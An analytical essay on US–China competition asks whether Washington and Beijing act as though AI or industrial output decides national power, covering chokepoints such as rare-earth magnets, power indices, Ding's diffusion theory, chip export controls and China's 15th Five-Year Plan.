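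Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, argued in 2010 that the United States had lost its place in batteries when it stopped making consumer electronics, because the firms that made batteries for those devices learned enough to make them for laptops and then cars. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball similarly argues that China took over the "unsexy basics" that American firms were glad to outsource and used them to move into more strategic goods. He expects American robots to be smarter and safer, but Chinese ones to be stronger and more durable because their components are better.

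The skills do not carry over to every product. Girishankar (2026) notes in *Tech Edge* that China makes more steel than the rest of the world combined, yet has no certified commercial jet engine in flight and cannot compete in the best machine tools. Jet engines share few parts with phones, and their makers need decades of experience with materials and certification. Japan is harder to reconcile with Grove's argument. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and cars, but Chinese firms still overtook them in electric vehicles. Subsidies and a huge home market helped China, so its success is only partly evidence about learning.

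### The five-dollar magnet

A cheap part can give its seller a great deal of power over the buyer. A $30,000 car might contain a $5 magnet. Without the magnet, the carmaker cannot ship the car. It saves $24,000 in materials and other costs by not building the car, but loses the remaining $6,000. A plant that makes 1,000 cars a day would lose $6 million a day, while the magnet maker would lose only $5,000 in sales. The buyer's loss is 1,200 times the seller's, but trade statistics would record only the $5,000.

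This gives more leverage the longer the buyer would have to go without supplies. Suppose a new supplier would need 400 working days to start production and the carmaker has enough magnets for 60. The plant would be idle for 340 days and lose about $2 billion. With enough magnets for 300 days, it would be idle for 100 days and lose $600 million. A 300-day stock would cost $1.5 million, a quarter of what the plant loses in one idle day.

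Companies often don't know that a magnet cutoff would affect them, because the magnets are inside motors that their suppliers bought from other suppliers. Magnets also come in too many shapes for a firm to stockpile them all. Low prices discourage competitors, and a new magnet plant would have to sell into a small market against an established producer that could cut its prices. Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it, because these obstacles are much easier to overcome after a cutoff, when companies know which parts they need and governments are willing to pay.

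After studying Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe, the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country gains power over a trading partner when the partner would find it much harder to do without the trade than the country itself would. The *Assessing Systemic Strengths* study counts 18 of 37 defence-related minerals as concentrated in China, and only five in the United States, Australia and Canada. That gives Beijing many possible chokepoints, but the count doesn't show which of the minerals buyers could replace.

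Planners have overestimated chokepoints before. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt because almost every German weapon needed bearings. The raids badly damaged the factories, but Germany drew on stocks, redesigned equipment, bought from Sweden and moved production elsewhere. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. An effective chokepoint can also provoke an attack. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan had few other sources, and its leaders chose to seize oil fields in south-east Asia and attack Pearl Harbor rather than give way.

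The AI theory also relies on a chokepoint, in advanced chips. A chokepoint favours whichever country controls the part, even if another country has more factories.

### Two ways to score power

The most widely used numerical measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist J. David Singer created in 1963. The data set behind it, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country's score is its average share of the world total across these six measures, so a score of 1 would mean it had the world's entire total of each. The highest score on record is the United States' in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a guide to the data.

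In 2007 China scored 0.199 on the index and the United States 0.142. The official series now runs to 2022, and the shares below are approximate figures for 2024. The steel data come from the World Steel Association and the military spending data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The index counts city dwellers somewhat differently from these shares, so the result only approximates an official score.

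| Component | China's share of the world total | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 53% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 16% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Military spending | 12% | 37% |
| **Average** | **23%** | **12%** |

On this index China is nearly twice as powerful as the United States, but steel accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. Without steel, China averages 17 percent and the United States 14 percent. Steel was a sensible stand-in for industrial strength in the 1960s, but the index has no component for electronics, software or the quality of weapons. It also can't be used as evidence for the industrial theory, because it was built on the assumption that steel and energy make a country powerful.

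In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley objects that measures like this add up a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A billion people produce a lot, but a poor country uses up most of its output keeping its population alive and its territory under control. Beckley argues that power depends on the surplus left after those needs are met. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that he estimates this surplus by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, and that he also uses GDP per person as a rough guide to military efficiency.

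The International Monetary Fund puts American GDP in 2026 at $32.6 trillion and Chinese GDP at $21.5 trillion, or about $95,000 and $15,000 per person. The American economy is 1.5 times as large and 6.2 times as rich per person, which makes the United States about nine times as powerful on Beckley's measure. That result depends heavily on exchange rates. *Projected world GDP ranking* (Statistics Times, 2026), using the IMF's October 2025 forecasts, reports that the Chinese economy is larger by 11.7 trillion international dollars at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. The American advantage on Beckley's measure then shrinks to about two to one. Purchasing power parity is probably the better basis for comparing spending on soldiers' pay and locally made weapons, while market rates are probably better for anything a country must import.

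Tested on Harrison's wartime figures, Beckley's measure gets one case right and one wrong. Before Japan invaded in 1937, China's GDP was about 1.4 times that of Japan and its colonies, but its income per person was less than half as high. Beckley's formula correctly rates Japan as stronger, and the Chinese economy did disintegrate under attack. The Soviet Union had about the same GDP as Germany and 40 percent of its income per person, so the formula makes Germany 2.5 times as strong. Germany lost, although the Soviet Union had powerful allies. Today, at market exchange rates, the formula ranks Germany slightly above China, which is hard to believe given how different their armed forces are. Beckley's measure seems to give too much weight to wealth per person, while CINC overweights size.

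Other measures fall between these extremes. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) finds that Chinese capabilities overtake American ones before 2060 in 26 of its scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. CINC already had China ahead in 2007.

### Qing China and the Soviet Union

High manufacturing output has not always brought national power, and China is one of the clearest examples. Kennedy's book reproduces the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates that Qing China made about 33 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, while Britain made 2 percent. In 1830 China still made 30 percent, about three times Britain's share. The two countries went to war over opium in 1839, and Britain won easily. China now again accounts for about a third of world manufacturing value added, according to the Belfer Center.

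Defenders of the industrial view have a good reply to this case. Bairoch's figures include cloth that families wove by hand in villages, work that could not produce steamships or modern guns. Britain already manufactured about four times as much per person as China in 1830, and its lead came from machines. Britain was the industrial power in that war, so Qing China's defeat is evidence against measuring strength by share of world output, but not against the belief that advanced manufacturing produces strength.

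The Soviet Union is harder to dismiss as an exception because its factories were modern. By the mid-1980s it made nearly twice as much steel as the United States and had ranked first in CINC for most of the previous decade, yet it collapsed in 1991. Soviet managers had to meet production targets rather than please customers, so they made large quantities of poor goods. The country also fell behind in computing while it devoted a very large share of its economy to the military, much as Kennedy's idea of overstretch would predict. With the same economic system, the Soviet Union had won a war of attrition against Germany in 1945. Output evidently mattered much more in that war than in four decades of peacetime competition.

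Defenders of the industrial theory can answer that Chinese companies, unlike Soviet ones, have to compete for customers abroad, which forces them to improve. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology think tank, expects China to follow its Asian neighbours from imitation to innovation, and cites China's supercomputers and high-speed trains. Competition abroad is a strong reason to expect better products but a weaker reason to expect profits, because a subsidised company can win customers abroad while it loses money at home.

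Another reply is that the Soviet Union was a serious rival for forty years despite its smaller and poorer economy. Lind (2024) describes scholars' continuing dispute over whether China is a true peer of the United States, and argues that the world has two superpowers. Even if a country never overtakes the United States on Beckley's measure, it might still be strong enough to defeat US forces near its own coast.

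### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that lasting advantage comes from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work across many industries. These technologies take decades to raise productivity because firms must reorganise their work and train people to use them. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, even if it didn't invent them. Ding's explanation differs from that of many scholars, who have thought that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, known as leading sectors, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

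Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain benefited less from its cotton mills than from the spread of iron machinery, which it owed to its many practical mechanics. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the day, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. American universities and technical schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and Ding thinks these engineers mattered more than a few brilliant scientists.

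In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and Kennedy and many others expected its rise to continue. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had far more people trained to use them, and Japan never caught up. Ding has applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Union, which was better at producing new technology than at getting it into general use. He has argued that observers overrate China for a similar reason.

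Japan is the hardest of these cases for the industrial theory to explain. China's lead in electric cars, batteries and drones looks like Japan's lead in televisions and memory chips, and on Ding's account such leads don't decide which country becomes more powerful. Defenders of the industrial theory could reply that batteries, electric motors and the electronics that control them are themselves general-purpose, since they now go into cars, drones, robots and power grids. They could add that, by Ding's own account, America rose by spreading a manufacturing technology. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much these components raise productivity in the industries that use them, not just on how many China sells.

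Ding's argument supports only a modified form of the AI theory. It gives good reasons to expect AI to matter enormously, because AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. But it contradicts the claim that the country with the best model will win within a few years. A lead of six to nine months is tiny compared with the decades that electricity and computers took to spread. AI might spread much faster, since it needs no new wiring and can help people learn to use it, but firms would still have to change how they work. If AI could also do most research and reorganise companies itself, Ding's historical pattern might no longer apply.

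Ding's theory also concerns long-run productivity rather than war or coercion. A magnet embargo can stop a factory within weeks, and a war of attrition can end within a few years, long before the gains from a general-purpose technology arrive. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the value of industrial output on these shorter timescales.

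## Does Washington act as if AI were decisive?

Governments call many technologies vital, so what they sacrifice for a technology is better evidence of what they believe. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the American tools for making them. For a lead in computing, it accepted that American firms would lose sales in one of their largest markets and that China would be more likely to retaliate.

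Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning for such controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, as under the older "sliding scale" policy, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

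Sullivan was talking about chips, though, not AI in particular. He mentioned AI as one part of computing, and named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most. In the same speech he praised the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. Someone who believed that national power comes from industrial output would also have welcomed that spending.

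Former officials have since described a motive closer to the AI theory. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, interviewed several of them for Wired, and the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes his findings in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published on Programmable Mutter. Key officials thought AI was nearing a point where it could give a country major military and economic advantages, and some thought self-improving AI might arrive soon. Farrell guesses that this prospect made losing leverage over China seem acceptable, because a country that developed self-improving AI first would have little need for that leverage.

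Transformer also attributes the controls partly to fears about AGI, but says those fears grew after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. The fears may therefore better explain why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it introduced them.

### The Action Plan and the refusal to slow down

The Trump administration uses stronger language. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. But according to the plan, the economic and military benefits will go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", which is not the same as having the best model. It also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck, rather than a lack of good models. The policy chapters, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), cover faster permits for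 data centres, more electricity, investment in drones and robots, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

On The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, says he now thinks it reads more like three dozen objectives than one strategy. He wrote it for the Washington of 2025, and hoped the same readers would understand it better once they took AGI slightly more seriously. So he didn't think he was writing for people who already held the AI theory.

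The $9 billion chip order for spy agencies that Miller cites as evidence of the American bet was still a request when he wrote. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the White House had approved the request but Congress had not. Officials were meanwhile redirecting $800 million from other purposes.

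Much of the money would go on catching up, because the classified networks on which the agencies run AI are physically separate from commercial data centres and lacked the Nvidia chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT need. The agencies use AI for jobs such as finding intercepted messages that analysts have overlooked. They would want help with those jobs whether or not they expected AI to decide the balance of power.

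The same story describes a dispute that fits the AI theory badly. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the two fought over whether the military could put the company's models to "any lawful use". A government convinced that the best models decide national power would be unlikely to blacklist, over contract terms, one of the few companies that make them. But Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's model.

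Trump has consistently refused to slow AI down. In May 2026 he postponed an order on sharing new models with the government before their release. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026). In September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and rival executives agreed, Trump answered with his slogan that whoever wins AI wins. Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that the lead is at least a year and perhaps two, well above Dan Wang's six to nine months.

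These refusals required less sacrifice from Trump than the 2022 controls did from Biden, since no American company lost a customer. Trump also rejects much of what would make AI decisive according to the strong form of the theory. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings a "hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. Someone who expected AI to improve itself until it could overpower another state's defences would find it harder to dismiss the danger of losing control of it. Trump seems to see AI as an extremely valuable industry in which the US leads, which doesn't require believing the AI theory.

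Trump's adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, wrote in reply to the labs that they should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the contest would probably not let private companies give up that lead.

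### Selling chips to China

Chip sales are the hardest part of Trump's policy to reconcile with the AI theory. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with Biden's limits. The chip is far from the company's best, but it is good at inference (running a model after training). The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes a protest letter from security experts and former officials, some from Trump's first administration, who called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

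In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption that such licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders, and can send China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it ships to American customers.

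Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits to China. The resulting policy closely resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, because it aims to keep China a generation behind rather than as far behind as possible.

The government also collects money on chips sold to China. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Trump put a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States. The tariff reaches chips bound for China because most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and the rule requires an independent laboratory to test them in the United States before export. Trump said the policy would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If compute decided which country was more powerful, a 25 percent duty would be poor compensation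 for letting China buy the chips.

Sacks has a better argument for the sales. He thinks it is safer to let Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a stronger reason to build its own. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same case more bluntly, saying Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. (China has since turned down the H200, so the policy has had little chance to work.) Like the wider case against chip controls, the argument is reasonable if the contest lasts for decades, but if AI will settle it within a few years, the sales help China when it matters most.

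Some of the people who made the policy don't expect AGI soon. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks told his podcast audience in 2025 that he would define winning as the whole world consolidating around "the American tech stack", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Action Plan proposes selling the stack in complete packages to friendly countries.

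Exports to allies are compatible with the AI theory, since they fund more research and give China nothing directly. But Sacks's idea of winning has little to do with a race for superintelligence. If other countries' hospitals and armies depend on American chips and software, Washington can threaten to cut them off, which gives it a chokepoint like the one China has in magnets.

### Nvidia and the divided administration

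Phenomenal World describes a split in the White House between a technology camp, which Sacks led, and national security officials who want to keep American chips from China. Sacks is no longer Trump's AI "czar", but he co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The security side has won some arguments. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had persuaded Trump not to offer Xi Blackwell chips at Busan. Lutnick was reportedly among them, although he favoured selling China an older chip.

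Congress is tougher than the president on technology exports to China. Miller writes in the Financial Times that the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a package of export-control bills. One, the Match Act, would close gaps that let companies in allied countries sell China chipmaking equipment that American companies cannot. Members of both chambers have also proposed limits on AI chip sales. Ball suggests on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Trump may be the most dovish president on China that the United States will have for quite some time. If he is right, the H200 decision reflects Trump's own views more than a lasting American view of power.

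Nvidia's interests explain its position fairly well. It sells chips to American labs that say they are racing China, and would like to sell them to Chinese labs too. It gains from a race, but loses when Washington tries to win it by denying China chips. Huang argues that the US is better off if China depends on American designs than if it goes without them. He also dismisses AI risks as overblown, and Trump made his "hoax" remark in a live phone call to Huang at a conference. Huang had unusual access to Trump, who made the decision, though none of this makes his argument wrong.

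### Tariffs, ownership stakes and excess capacity

Rubio evidently saw no need to choose between the theories. In a June 2025 speech, he in effect summarized the industrial theory, saying that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths and that American industry depended on potential adversaries who could "hold it over our head". Farrell quotes the speech in Programmable Mutter. A month later Rubio, who was also Trump's national security adviser, was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan.

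The government has since bought stakes in industrial companies, which American governments rarely do outside a financial crisis. The Pentagon took a substantial stake in the company that runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California and agreed to buy its output for ten years. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of Intel, the chipmaker. The mine deal is good evidence of concern about supply chains. The Intel stake is more ambiguous, because believers in either theory would want chip factories at home.

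The broadest industrial measure is still a proposal. On 25 November 2026, the US Trade Representative's office (USTR 2026) announced that 14 economies had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, meaning overcapacity that government policy creates or sustains, and that this burdened American commerce. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) lists the harms USTR found, including lost American jobs and investment, and security risks from relying on parts made in non-market economies.

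USTR proposed a duty of up to 20 percent on Chinese goods, which could rise to 40 percent if it judges that China has not kept its existing commitments. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) stresses that the proposal is not in force. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. The actual increase would be smaller, because USTR would subtract a forced-labour duty that importers have paid since July. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) puts the additional charge on Chinese goods at up to 10 percent. Tariffs of roughly 25 percent from Trump's first term would continue.

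The findings suggest that Washington cares about factories, but they are weaker evidence that it plans to outproduce China. USTR opened the investigations in March 2026, the month after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's earlier tariffs, so the administration probably wanted new tariffs before it had the findings. The list of 14 also includes the European Union, Japan and South Korea, whose factories the United States would need in an industrial contest with China. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, a CSIS analysis, Gundermann (2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve excess capacity.

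The administration was also careful with Beijing. It exempted about $30 billion of Chinese goods and kept the proposed rate within the truce's 20 percent cap. An official quoted in Business Standard's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including India and China* said "we are seeking stability with the Chinese". Trump has treated both chips and tariffs as bargaining tools, but neither theory supports bargaining with whatever decides national power.

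### Did AI companies sell Washington the race?

Some critics think the talk of a race reflects lobbying more than belief. Transformer traces it to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulating facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data.

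The companies got some of what they asked for. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Action Plan promised to remove regulations. Trump's main AI appointees came from the same circle of investors and technology firms.

Transformer grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", but it is hard to identify them by their financial interests. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after *Situational Awareness* appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others accept his forecast, but someone who sincerely believed it would have invested in the same things. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to explain as salesmanship, although Sacks suspects him of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

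Lobbying also does not easily explain particular policies, because the companies wanted opposite things. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and both said this would help America win. The 2022 controls went against Nvidia's interests. People from universities and research institutes, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, did much of the work on them. Some of these institutes had links to the industry through Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded them and had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Lobbying probably did more to spread the language of a race than to decide policy. It also did not always persuade officials, one of whom concluded that Altman's story about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

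### Whose bet is it?

The spending figures support Ball's point that the AI bet belongs mostly to private firms. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) finds that the money committed under federal AI contracts rose from $261 million in its 2022 review to $675 million in its 2024 review. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending $320 billion in 2025, according to Phenomenal World. Federal spending has grown since those reviews, but even the full $9 billion for the spy agencies would be about 1.4 percent of the $650 billion that Chan says the same four companies planned to spend in 2026. The largest public sum discussed here is the CHIPS Act's $52 billion, and much of that was for factories. Sullivan called it more than the real cost of the Manhattan Project.

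The government contributes more than its spending shows. It can open federal land to data centres, speed up their permits and block state regulations, which a company might value more than a subsidy. The Action Plan relies heavily on such measures and calls for "private-sector-led innovation". But these measures cost the Treasury little, and a government might offer them to any large industry that was investing hundreds of billions of dollars at home.

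Relying on private firms also limits Washington's ability to carry out its own strategy. The government did not choose how much compute to build, and it has told the labs they are free to slow down. If they did so together, as Amodei proposed, American AI would slow down whatever Trump said about brakes, unless he ordered them to continue.

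## Does Beijing act as if industrial output were decisive?

Beijing's beliefs should be easier to identify than Washington's, because Xi Jinping has far more power over Chinese companies than Trump has over American ones, and his government publishes its priorities in speeches and five-year plans. But Chinese leaders promise something to almost every industry in these texts, so they are most useful where one goal clearly ranks above another.

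Xi came closest to stating the industrial theory on 10 April 2020, in a speech to the Communist Party's top economic commission, *Major Issues Concerning China’s Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (Xi, 2020). He told officials to tighten foreign production chains' dependence on China so that China could deter other countries from cutting off its supplies. He also said that China must not give up any kind of manufacturing. Covid-19 had just provided an example of what factories could do, as China's capacity to make face masks rose from 10 million a day at the end of January to 500 million a day by the time he spoke.

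The party did not publish Xi's speech until November. The official English version in China Daily (2021) is milder, replacing the Chinese text's reference to dependence on China with a call to "deepen China's involvement" in global industrial chains.

The speech is strong evidence that Xi valued chokepoints well before the American chip controls of October 2022, but weaker evidence that he thought industry would decide which country was stronger. Washington had put the telecoms company Huawei on an export blacklist the year before the speech, and Xi presented other countries' dependence on China as a defence against further measures of that kind. The first priority he set out was to expand demand at home.

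Since 2023 Xi has summed up his economic policy as "new quality productive forces", a Marxist phrase for growth from innovation rather than from more labour and capital. He introduced it on a tour of Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province with a lot of old heavy industry, according to Qiushi's *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024). The phrase doesn't favour either theory. Xi has applied it to new energy, new materials and advanced manufacturing, but Xinhua's *Xi's article on new quality productive forces to be published* (2024) reports that he calls innovation its core element. AI fits that description at least as well as batteries do.

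### The Five-Year Plan and AI Plus

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) gives a better idea of how Beijing ranks its priorities. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the part on industry comes right after the general objectives and before the parts on science and digital technology. Planners promise to keep manufacturing's share of the economy "at an appropriate level", strengthen China's advantage in rare earths and build reserves of materials. They use their most urgent language, a call for "unconventional measures", only for a list that begins with chips, machine tools and high-end instruments and does not include AI models.

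But the plan doesn't put a number on the "appropriate level". None of its 20 headline indicators covers manufacturing, while one is for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP. (Chinese statisticians count the making of computers and other electronics in that category, so it is partly a target for factories.) The planners also admit that China has strong supply and weak demand, and want households to consume much more. This is hardly a plan to maximise output, though believers in the industrial theory might also want more consumption, since factories need customers.

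China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Some increase was inevitable, because this is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular, as DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out. The commitment to explore paths to general AI takes up half a sentence and comes after AI agents and robots. The planners promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

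Chatham House's *China’s Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction* (2025) describes the plan's main aim as global leadership in innovation by 2030, with companies using the results widely in advanced manufacturing. On this reading, Beijing sees AI and industry as complements, and wants AI largely because its factories can use it.

The same idea underlies "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI across the economy that China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in August 2025. Its best-known targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The targets come without a definition of penetration, and smart devices include AI phones, laptops, watches and connected cars. China could get most of the way to 70 percent through people replacing their phones, without any factory changing how it works. The targets are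 therefore better evidence of Beijing's aims than they will be of its success.

A later manufacturing plan from the industry ministry and eight other agencies is more specific. According to American Affairs, it calls for three to five general-purpose industrial models in use by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents. Georgetown University's CSET translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, also includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark companies.

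Still, science comes first among AI Plus's six fields, ahead of industry. The State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries, and it supports work on AI chips and very large computing clusters. Faster research is also part of the AI theory, but the State Council doesn't extend the argument to self-improving AI.

Xi struck a similar balance in April 2025, when he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. In Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he says that China needs breakthroughs in basic theory to "win superiority" in AI and must master high-end chips. His call for Chinese AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" therefore does not seem to show that Beijing cares little about the frontier.

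Miller argues in the Financial Times that when Chinese leaders talk about "great changes unseen in a century", they do not mean that AI is transforming geopolitics. That was probably right when they adopted the phrase, and in the 2020 speech Xi used it to introduce the pandemic, but the claim is now too strong. In July 2026, Xi recalled the effects of the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then mentioned the "great changes" and went straight on to AI (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). These comparisons are closer to Ding's theory of slow diffusion than to either of the theories that Miller contrasts.

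### Several races at once

Kyle Chan's description of China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" captures what these texts have in common better than "industrial output-pilled" does. He used the phrase on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). His April testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), describes China as competing at once in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, while also trying to make its own chips.

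Chinese labs compete on efficiency mainly because chips are scarce. They rely heavily on designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each fragment of text, and on storing parameters less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 15 chips at 16 bits and 4 chips at 4 bits. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, built one of its Kimi models to run at 4 bits. American labs use the same methods, but Chan thinks they matter much more to Chinese labs, "largely out of necessity".

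Chip scarcity explains China's push into robotics less well. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. China would have good reason to do all this even with unlimited chips, because it already makes the motors, batteries and sensors that robots need.

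It is easiest to give Beijing too much credit in the race for adoption. Many Chinese labs release open-weight models. Companies began doing this for their own reasons, although Ball treats it as part of a national strategy. Alibaba released its first open Qwen models in August 2023, and DeepSeek followed that November. Releasing the weights lets a lab with few chips and little reputation abroad gain users without having to run the model for all of them.

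The state's 2017 AI plan endorsed open source in general terms, but AI Plus, which set out detailed support for open-source communities, came two years after Qwen. By November 2026, promoting open source had become official diplomacy. The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang stressed China's commitment to open source and warned against a "digital iron curtain". Beijing seems to have adopted a policy that was already working, so the origin of open weights is poor evidence of what Xi believes. His decision to let companies keep releasing them is better evidence, because the government could stop them.

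### Factories, data centres and state money

Miller's strongest claim about how Beijing acts is that China puts disproportionate sums into advanced manufacturing instead of AI data centres. He gives no figures, and the available ones are hard to compare. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average planned 2026 spending per company at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But the gap mostly reflects differences between the companies. American firms have more money and can buy the best chips, so the gap would exist whatever Xi believed.

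State funds are a fairer test of Beijing's priorities. The national AI fund has 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), American Affairs reports. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much. A new $138 billion venture capital fund has robots and other embodied AI among its main targets. This pattern of funding favours physical goods over models. But the state-owned Bank of China has also announced a trillion yuan of funding for the whole AI industry, from chips to applications. A loan to a chip factory would count as AI spending under the bank's programme but as manufacturing almost anywhere else, so nobody can divide the total neatly between the two theories.

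Local governments also decide much of the spending. CSIS estimates that they account for 80 percent of the contest for state support. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. It has also budgeted 10 billion yuan over four years for vouchers that help AI companies rent computing power, so the larger reward for industrial products does not show a clear preference for factories. City officials are promoted for delivering visible results in the sectors Beijing favours, and they evidently expect both kinds of spending to impress their superiors.

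### Refusing the H200

Xi refused Nvidia's H200 even though Chinese labs were short of computing power and the chip was much better than anything they had previously been able to buy legally. This refusal is the best single piece of evidence for Miller's view. Miller infers from it that Xi was not worried about compute.

There are at least two other explanations. One is security. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. The other is protection of Chinese chipmakers. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, plans to make 500,000 chips. If Chinese labs could buy H200s freely, many would, and Huawei would lose sales and the programmers who find faults in its software. A government that cared a great deal about AI might accept slower progress for a few years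 to get a supply of chips that Washington couldn't cut off.

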